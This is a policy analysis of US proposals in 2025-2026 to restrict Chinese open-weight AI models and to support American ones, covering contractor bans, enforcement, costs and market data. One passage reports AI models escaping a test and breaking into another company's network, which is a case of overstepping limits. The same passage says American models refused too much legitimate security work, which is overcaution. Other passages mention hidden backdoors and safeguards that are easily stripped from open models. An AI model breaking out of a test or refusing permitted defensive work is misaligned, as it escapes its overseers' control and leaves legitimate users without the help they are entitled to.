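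If the ban covered only government work, the programmer could use Composer 2 for an airline but would have to switch to another model for the Air Force. The company could enforce this with separate accounts, but reused code would be harder to control. Suppose she wrote a map component for the airlines with Composer 2 and a colleague later copied it into the Air Force's flight software. It is unclear whether either would have broken the rule, but any flaw in the component would now be in a military system.

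A ban on the whole company would prevent this, but it would also cover activities that pose little risk to the military, such as running a customer service chatbot on Qwen. Large cloud companies would have to choose between hosting Chinese models and keeping their federal contracts, unless Congress exempted them.

The company might also break the rule without knowing it, since Anysphere did not at first disclose that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. The Huawei rules required contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry", which meant checking the information they already had, without an outside audit. By that standard, the company could probably have relied on Anysphere's description until the use of Kimi became public. The list of models and their origins that the House committees proposed in November would give contractors a better source to check.

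### Measures against private use in 2025

In 2025, the administration considered several measures that would also have affected companies without federal contracts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about threats from these developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
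- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect American supply chains.

An Entity List designation seems unlikely to "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", as Axios wrote it would. Downloading published weights supplies nothing to the developer, so the list does not forbid it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase was running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its products in the summer of 2026, although Z.ai was already on the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A designation might still deter cautious companies, and it would complicate matters for those that need to work closely with the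 developer.

The executive order on hosting could have had a much larger effect. No available test can rule out a backdoor, so a host could not honestly guarantee that a model was secure. Microsoft or Amazon would have had to accept an unknown risk for a small fee per token, and would probably have stopped offering the models.

The draft supply-chain rules could have gone furthest. Commerce probably had in mind the powers it had used against Kaspersky. The advisory would have been the mildest of the four because companies could have ignored it, though a bank's lawyers might have treated it almost as a ban.

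Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios counted among the key voices on that side, had left by July 2026.

### The revival and retreat in the summer of 2026

Moonshot's introduction of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the idea of a ban. Axios reported four days later that officials who favored restrictions had gained influence, but one of its sources did not expect a formal ban. "What's actually happening is slower and more durable," the source said, pointing to procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

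Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He wrote that the government could create enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". He advised against scaring the large cloud companies out of hosting Chinese models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

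Ball's warning applies to the 2025 hosting order. If American hosts stopped offering DeepSeek, a startup that wanted it could buy access from DeepSeek's own service, and the startup's customer data would go to China. Hosting the model in the United States mostly removes this risk, so the order would then have increased it.

When Cotton's letter reached Lutnick, he, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had spent weeks discussing how far to restrict Chinese AI, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use, which was closer to what Cotton wanted.

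A ban on cloud companies' dealings would have kept the biggest American hosts from lawfully offering K3, because its license requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. The ban would have had much less effect on models whose developers require no agreement.

Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta privately opposed the restrictions, arguing that open models speed up innovation and help defend computer systems. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the case publicly on July 24, in his first post on X. In August, the Times reported that the administration had shifted its attention to making American models more competitive. The Decoder described this as backing off "for now". Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

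The White House also left Chinese models out of its new framework for advanced AI. The framework lets developers volunteer their closed models for government review before release and does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that officials were negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately, as "an access and procurement fight". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the framework could help Chinese developers because it places no requirements on them.

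The retreat was partial. On September 8, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It resembled the advisory that officials had rejected in 2025, although the part that Bot Mutiny quotes is about how the companies trained their models, not the danger of using them. The DHS order against DeepSeek became public in October, after Xi's visit. The timing may have been deliberate, but the administration has not explained the delay.

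Beijing objected the day after the order became public. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicizing trade and technology, TechSpot reported. She said China would protect the rights and interests of its companies, but announced no specific retaliation.

As of early December, none of the 2025 proposals to restrict private use of Chinese models appears to have taken effect. American companies can still download, host and sell the models.

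### The case for acting early

Supporters of restrictions rely heavily on the history of Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Section 889 did not fully apply to contractors until 2020. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found the same pattern with DJI, whose inexpensive drones had spread among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025. The committees believe AI is following the same path.

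This is a good argument for acting while companies can still switch models easily, although removing a model should cost far less than removing Huawei's equipment did.

The poor state of auditing is another reason to ban Chinese models from the most sensitive work. The government doesn't have to prove that Kimi has a backdoor before barring contractors from writing missile software with it. If an American model can do the job almost as well, the ban costs a little money and removes a risk that nobody can measure. That reasoning is much weaker for Airbnb's customer service, where the savings are large and a hidden flaw would do less harm.

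Some officials also object to the models' political content. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models are "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Political content matters little for most routine business tasks.

Another reason for a ban is to punish distillation, since many Americans would rather not reward a company that copied its abilities from American models. But a company that downloads free weights often pays the developer nothing, as in Airbnb's case, so banning the weights would take little revenue from China. Action against Moonshot's paid service or licensing agreements would hurt the company more directly.

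### Enforcing a ban on published weights

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that the administration could impose procurement bans but that "it's ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models". Anyone can get the models' weights from Hugging Face or file-sharing networks, and a company can run its copy on machines with no internet connection, where no regulator could see it. Tom's Hardware adds that companies routinely retrain and compress these models, or use them to train others, until the original is hard to identify. Users could get around a block on DeepSeek's website with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

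These problems are more serious for a ban on private use than for one on contractors. A contractor has to declare what it uses, and an employee who knows the declaration is false can report the company under the False Claims Act and receive a share of what the government recovers. Most contractors would probably comply even though no inspector could check their servers.

A ban on private use could reduce use of the models without stopping every download. Few companies own enough chips to run K3 themselves. If the large American hosts stopped offering it, most users would have to find another model, although a determined company could still rent chips and load the weights. Downloaded copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

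Chan also warned that a ban could raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as expression. Model weights may be different, because people can't read them and seldom publish them to communicate an idea. The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and weights on an American server don't collect any. The government would probably have to defend a ban on weights by citing the possibility of backdoors, for which it has published no evidence.

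A contractor ban raises fewer constitutional problems, since the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers.

### Costs, cyber defense and commercial interests

Tom's Hardware compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.87 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $50. That 57-fold difference overstates what a ban would cost, because few companies would replace a cheap model with the most expensive one available. American models have cost closer to two and a half to four times as much as Chinese models of similar ability. Coinbase is a more informative example, having cut its AI spending nearly in half while processing more tokens, partly by using GLM-5.2 and Kimi. Returning to its earlier mix of models could roughly double its bill, or more than double it if usage stayed at the higher level.

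Federal contractors would pass some of the extra cost on to taxpayers, because the government reimburses many of them for their expenses. The extra cost would probably be small compared with the price of a weapons system, but it would be harder to absorb for a small software company that sells to a civilian agency.

Security teams also use open models to find and fix flaws, and Hugging Face argues that these models can outperform commercial ones at this, according to The Decoder. Teams can run them privately, without sending details of an unpatched flaw to another company. An aide told CNBC that the House committees were examining whether defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

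A ban would do little to keep Chinese models from attackers. The committees reported that hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American rule on hosting would not have stopped them, but could make it harder for an American bank to test its own systems with the same tool. Exceptions for security research, like the waivers in section 1532, would reduce this problem.

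Both sides in the debate stand to gain commercially. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and were planning to go public, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. One Axios source said leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment.

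The companies that opposed restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its own product. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the companies' motives, but a competitor's warning about a backdoor could still be correct, so officials need evidence from someone with less at stake.

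### Prospects in the next Congress

The 2027 defense bill is the quickest way to turn Cotton's proposal into law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported that AI and supply chains were among the leading China issues in the two proposals. Congress could extend section 1532 with a few words, by moving other Chinese developers from the optional provision to the fixed one, but that would cover only military contracts. A government-wide ban would need broader language like section 889's.

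If the two chambers do not agree on a final bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to start again. S. 765 will also lapse unless Congress passes it by then.

Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cotton and the two Republicans who led the House investigation will lose their chairmanships. The effort could still continue, because Democrats have criticized Trump for being too lenient toward China on chips, and Representative Ro Khanna wants the government to publish more of its tests of Chinese models. A ban limited to government work could win support from both parties, as the DeepSeek ban did in 2025.

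Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told CNBC in July that he expected Congress and the administration to make clear they did not want American companies to adopt Chinese models. They can do that through hearings, advisories and letters to companies, without a new law. A binding ban on private use would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump has been reluctant to upset his negotiations with Xi.

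## American open-weight models as an alternative

By November 2026, American companies could download an American model that was almost as capable as DeepSeek's latest and apparently cost the same to use. But no American developer had shown that it could earn enough from publishing a model's weights to pay for training it, and the federal government had made few known commitments to help.

In his third proposal to Lutnick, Cotton asked the government to nurture an open American ecosystem and predicted that customers "will prefer an American option". Customers probably would choose an American model that was as good and as cheap as a Chinese one, but it is much less certain that they would pay extra for it. If they prefer American models only when quality and price are equal, they will pay no more than DeepSeek charges, and developers will not have a premium of, say, 30% to help cover the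 cost of training.

### Why published weights earn so little

Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, rents computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site for about $150 million a month, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. On October 16, 2026, Reflection published the weights of its flagship model, Beam 1.0, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying Reflection. A hosting company can therefore download Beam, run it on its own chips and charge customers for access. Competition among hosts then pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to cover training.

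Reflection can host Beam itself, but it would need an enormous number of customers to cover its rent at Colossus 2. Open-weight models on OpenRouter earned roughly 6 cents per million tokens in November. At that price, Reflection would have to sell 2,500 trillion tokens a month to pay the rent, even if running the model cost nothing. OpenRouter's total traffic was about 210 trillion tokens a week, or 900 trillion a month.

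Developers of closed models avoid this problem because they control who sells access and on what terms, so their prices can include the cost of training. OpenAI did publish two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described them as "the result of billions of dollars of research". The company could afford to give that research away because it sells other models.

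Chinese developers have the same difficulty. Chan and O'Brien reported that Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan ($694 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan ($107 million). American developers are therefore competing with prices that may not last. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which looks like an attempt to collect some of the money that hosts would otherwise keep.

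### The strongest models in November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and other skills into one index. The table uses the company's mid-November comparison of open-weight models. The costs appear to be averages per task on the index, and the last column shows the number of hosted versions that Artificial Analysis lists.

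| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost | Hosted versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | $1.54 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 33 | $0.18 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 | $0.90 | 29 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 31 | $0.18 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 18 | $0.23 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (US) | 14 | $0.13 | 9 |

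A company with routine work could choose Inkling 2 Small over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and give up very little. It would save 80% compared with GLM-5.3, which scored only one point higher. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15 points higher than any American model, so a company that needs the most capable open weights still has to use Chinese ones. The index is an average, so a model that scores well may still be poor at the one task a company cares about.

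American developers had been much further behind in the spring. At the end of April, the ten best open-weight models all came from China, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 and an earlier Nemotron. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reported that the original Inkling took the American lead in July with a score of 41. That score can't be compared directly with the newer Inkling 2 Small's, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a version of its index on which models generally score lower.

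The Chinese lead is large among small models, which companies can run on their own machines. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scores 6 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, scored 20 in the November comparison.

Price per token can be misleading because some models use many more tokens than others for the same task. In July, The Decoder reported that Inkling cost $4.68 per million output tokens, slightly more than comparable Chinese models. But it used an average of 25,000 output tokens per index task, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2. At those averages, GLM-5.2's output would cost less per task than Inkling's only if Z.ai charged less than $2.72 per million tokens (4.68 × 25 ÷ 43).

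Licenses give neither country a clear advantage. Muse Glimmer and Beam both come under Apache 2.0, but DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT license. Artificial Analysis (2026) rates models on openness, taking account of their licenses and how much developers disclose about training. Muse Glimmer scored 44 out of 100, the same as GLM-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The main exception is Kimi K3, which requires an agreement from large hosts.

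Customers mostly use the Chinese models. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had more than six times as many hosted versions as Inkling 2 Small, which suggests greater demand, although Inkling may have had less time to attract hosts.

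Some closed American models are also cheap. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per index task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 $0.26 and xAI's Grok 4.5 $0.31, all less than GLM-5.2 at $0.32, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These models would suit a company that only wants a low bill, but not one that wants to run a model privately or retrain it.

### How American developers pay for their models

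Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, uses its free weights to attract customers to Tinker, a paid service that lets them train a model further on their own data. Investors put about $2 billion into the company in 2025, so it has time to find out whether enough customers will pay.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training the original Inkling. If Congress extended a contractor ban to models trained on Chinese models' output, the ban would cover Inkling, the leading American open-weight model in July. It is unclear whether Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 in the same way.

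Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, which would cover roughly two and a half years of rent at Colossus 2, but its other expenses include a $1 billion computing deal with the cloud company Nebius. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million a year, about a thirtieth of its current rent, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. FutureSearch also gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top-ranked open-weight model at any time before 2028. In October, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy the company.

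Nvidia has a better reason than most companies to give models away, because anyone who runs its Nemotron models needs chips. 孙 (2026) makes this point in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* ("Behind America's turn to 'open source' AI is a 'two-track competition' in response to China's rise") and expects the United States to pursue both closed and open models. Closed models would earn money and keep the lead in ability, while open models would compete for developers and technical standards. Nvidia would also benefit from wider use of Chinese open models if customers ran them on its chips.

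Meta and Google can pay for open models out of their advertising revenue. That makes them financially safer than Reflection, but their commitment to open models depends on their other business interests. Meta published its Llama models for years, then kept its Muse Spark models closed, and returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer in August 2026. It also said it would publish Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

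The startup Arcee AI also released an open-weight model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, in April under the Apache 2.0 license and called it "the strongest open model ever released outside of China", Data Phoenix reported. Thinking Machines overtook it within months. At that pace, a small company has little time to make money from a lead.

### What the government has done

The White House endorsed open models a year before Cotton wrote. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gave them strategic value. The plan recommended making it easier for startups and academics to rent computing power without long contracts, and expanding a National Science Foundation program that shares computing resources with researchers. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

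In August 2025, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, for the nonprofit Ai2 to develop open models for science. The foundation's share equals two weeks of Reflection's rent at Colossus 2.

The Commerce Department also runs an export program for American AI. It invited companies to form consortiums and offer foreign customers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, with diplomatic and financial support from the government. Yang reported in *Washington launches export initiative* that applications would close at the end of June, a month before Cotton's letter. Consortium members may not be from, or controlled by, China or other "countries of concern". The program could help get foreign customers to build on American technology, as Cotton wants. But Yang describes no requirement that the models be open, so a package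 built around a closed model could qualify.

The White House exempted open models from its voluntary review in August 2026, which spared their developers a possible delay of up to 30 days but gave them no money. According to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security later that month and omitted open-weight AI. The omission does not forbid anyone from funding open models, but it suggests they were not a priority.

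Reflection's agreements with the government show how uncertain federal support can be. In May, it signed an agreement covering 17 national laboratories with the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science. It also has agreements to work on Pentagon networks. FutureSearch describes all of these as unpriced memoranda that could bring in $100 million overnight or nothing.

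In the open letter of July 24, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies asked for wider access to computing power and for investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. The letter does not mention China. Its 25 original signatories included Reflection and Arcee, which would benefit directly. Xinhua counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made that request in December.

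The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, which would protect those who meet set conditions from some liability. This protection could persuade a cautious company such as Google to publish more weights, because nobody can control how others use a model after its release. It would do little for Reflection, whose main problem is the cost of computing.

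### The Democratic senators' letter of August 4

Six days after Cotton wrote, five Democratic senators sent a letter to Lutnick and five other senior officials, arguing that the administration itself was driving customers toward Chinese models (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators were Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff. Warner is vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, which Cotton chairs.

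Their main example was a June 12 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The senators accepted that the security concern may have been real but objected that the government had given only a vague explanation and negotiated in private.

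They argued that customers who might lose access without notice "will plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by adopting Chinese models. This is a good argument for open weights, since nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. It could support adopting American open models as much as Chinese ones, but in June the best open models were Chinese.

The senators' evidence that this had already happened is weaker. They wrote that the stock price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List, presumably Z.ai, roughly doubled after the suspension. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so investors may have been reacting to the new model. Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter had already passed 30% in February, four months before the suspension.

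Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought price mattered more. "Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption," he said in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). He agreed that the administration's unpredictability made matters worse, but said China is unpredictable too, since Beijing might block foreigners from getting its newest models.

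The senators shared Cotton's worry about American dependence on Chinese models and about the security risks. But they wanted the government to restrict American models less arbitrarily, while Cotton wanted it to restrict Chinese ones. They asked for the standards, legal authorities and appeal procedures behind the decisions to restrict American models, and eventually for a law. They also asked whether the administration had considered that its actions might strengthen Chinese developers. They did not propose a contractor ban or any support for American open models, so meeting all their requests would not make American models cheaper.

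### The House Republicans' appeal of November 20

Garbarino and Moolenaar, the two House chairmen who had investigated Airbnb and Cursor, came closer to Cotton's position. On November 20, hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen, they urged him to promote low-cost American models. They asked him to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' products.

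These requests specify much of what Cotton left vague. Federal computing would directly reduce a developer's largest expense, but the government would have to decide which companies deserved it, and scientists already use the national laboratories' computers. Federal purchases are harder to turn into income for developers. An agency can download Beam for free, so Reflection would earn money only if the agency bought hosting, technical support or a customized version.

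The chairmen expected government use to make private companies more confident in American models. Cotton hoped to influence the same companies by barring contractors from using Chinese ones. The two approaches are compatible, but the chairmen's is less likely to raise contractors' costs if American models turn out to be worse.

Reuters reported on November 18 that the administration was also considering a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Disclosure could embarrass some companies into switching, but like the senators' proposals, it would not fund any American model.

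### Misuse of models that nobody can withdraw

If the government helps American companies publish stronger models, criminals will get them too. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that users can often easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. He cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that in July the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

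When ordered to suspend Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could disable it worldwide within hours. If it had published the weights, the same order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but not other people from using the copies they already had. The companies behind the July letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace.

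The companies replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Democratic senators' letter gives an example from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. The victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too much of the work. The companies also argued that outsiders can examine open models and find flaws, and that closed models can be stolen or fail unnoticed.

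Another reply is that attackers already have Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American open model no more capable than that would add little to what they can do. Refusing to publish it would mainly deprive legitimate users of an American choice. This argument applies to all of the American open models in the November comparison, and probably to the cheap models for everyday work that Cotton wanted, but not to an open model as strong as the best closed ones. Such a model would give attackers those abilities months earlier than they would otherwise get them. The government could therefore support open models up to roughly the level already available from China and be much more careful about stronger ones.

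Before publishing a model's weights, developers can test how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, according to The Decoder. It published the original model's weights after concluding that even the altered version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

The government's review covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Open models need it more, because a developer can still correct or withdraw a closed model after release, while a review before release is the last chance to prevent harm from an open one. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the review to open models. Reviewing the most capable open models would be sensible, but a slow review of ordinary ones would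 give Chinese developers an advantage.

### Whether customers care about nationality

Most existing evidence cannot test Cotton's prediction, because until recently customers had no American open model of similar quality to choose. Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek shows that it cared more about a 90% saving than about the model's nationality, but it might still have picked an American model at the same price.

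Other customers' choices suggest that price usually matters more, though nationality matters for some work. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that he increasingly used DeepSeek because "we need something good enough". DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models, according to Gioino. If many companies do the same, American developers could charge more for sensitive work but would have to match Chinese prices for the rest.

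American models such as gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 and Gemma 4 had been widely adopted when they performed well enough and had permissive licenses, according to a spring 2026 commentary on PodRocket. This offers some support for Cotton, but Chinese models with those qualities are popular too, so it doesn't show how much being American affected adoption.

Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now allow a better comparison. They differ by two points on the index, seem to cost the same, and are both available from American hosts. If American companies with similar work chose Inkling much more often than DeepSeek, that would be good evidence for Cotton's prediction. OpenRouter could check this in its data, though it would have to account for DeepSeek being better known and for any difference in how well the models do particular jobs.

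Price changes would show how strongly companies prefer American models. Suppose 1,000 companies choose between two equally good models at the same price, and 800 pick the American one. If its price then rises by 25% and only 300 stay, the other 500 preferred an American model but not enough to pay 25% more for it. In that case, American developers could win most of the market by matching Chinese prices, but they could not expect most customers to pay extra to help fund training.

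A marketplace could also run an experiment by showing the developer's country to only a random half of its new customers. The disclosure rule the administration was considering would be a rougher test. If companies dropped Chinese models after having to disclose them, and prices and quality had not changed, the likely reason would be how their customers or investors felt about China.

Cotton's prediction also covered foreign customers, who may not share American preferences. The June order singled out foreign nationals. A bank in Singapore that lost Fable 5 for 18 days might now see an American supplier as a risk. Running American weights on its own computers would reduce that risk, which is probably the best commercial argument for the open models Cotton wanted.
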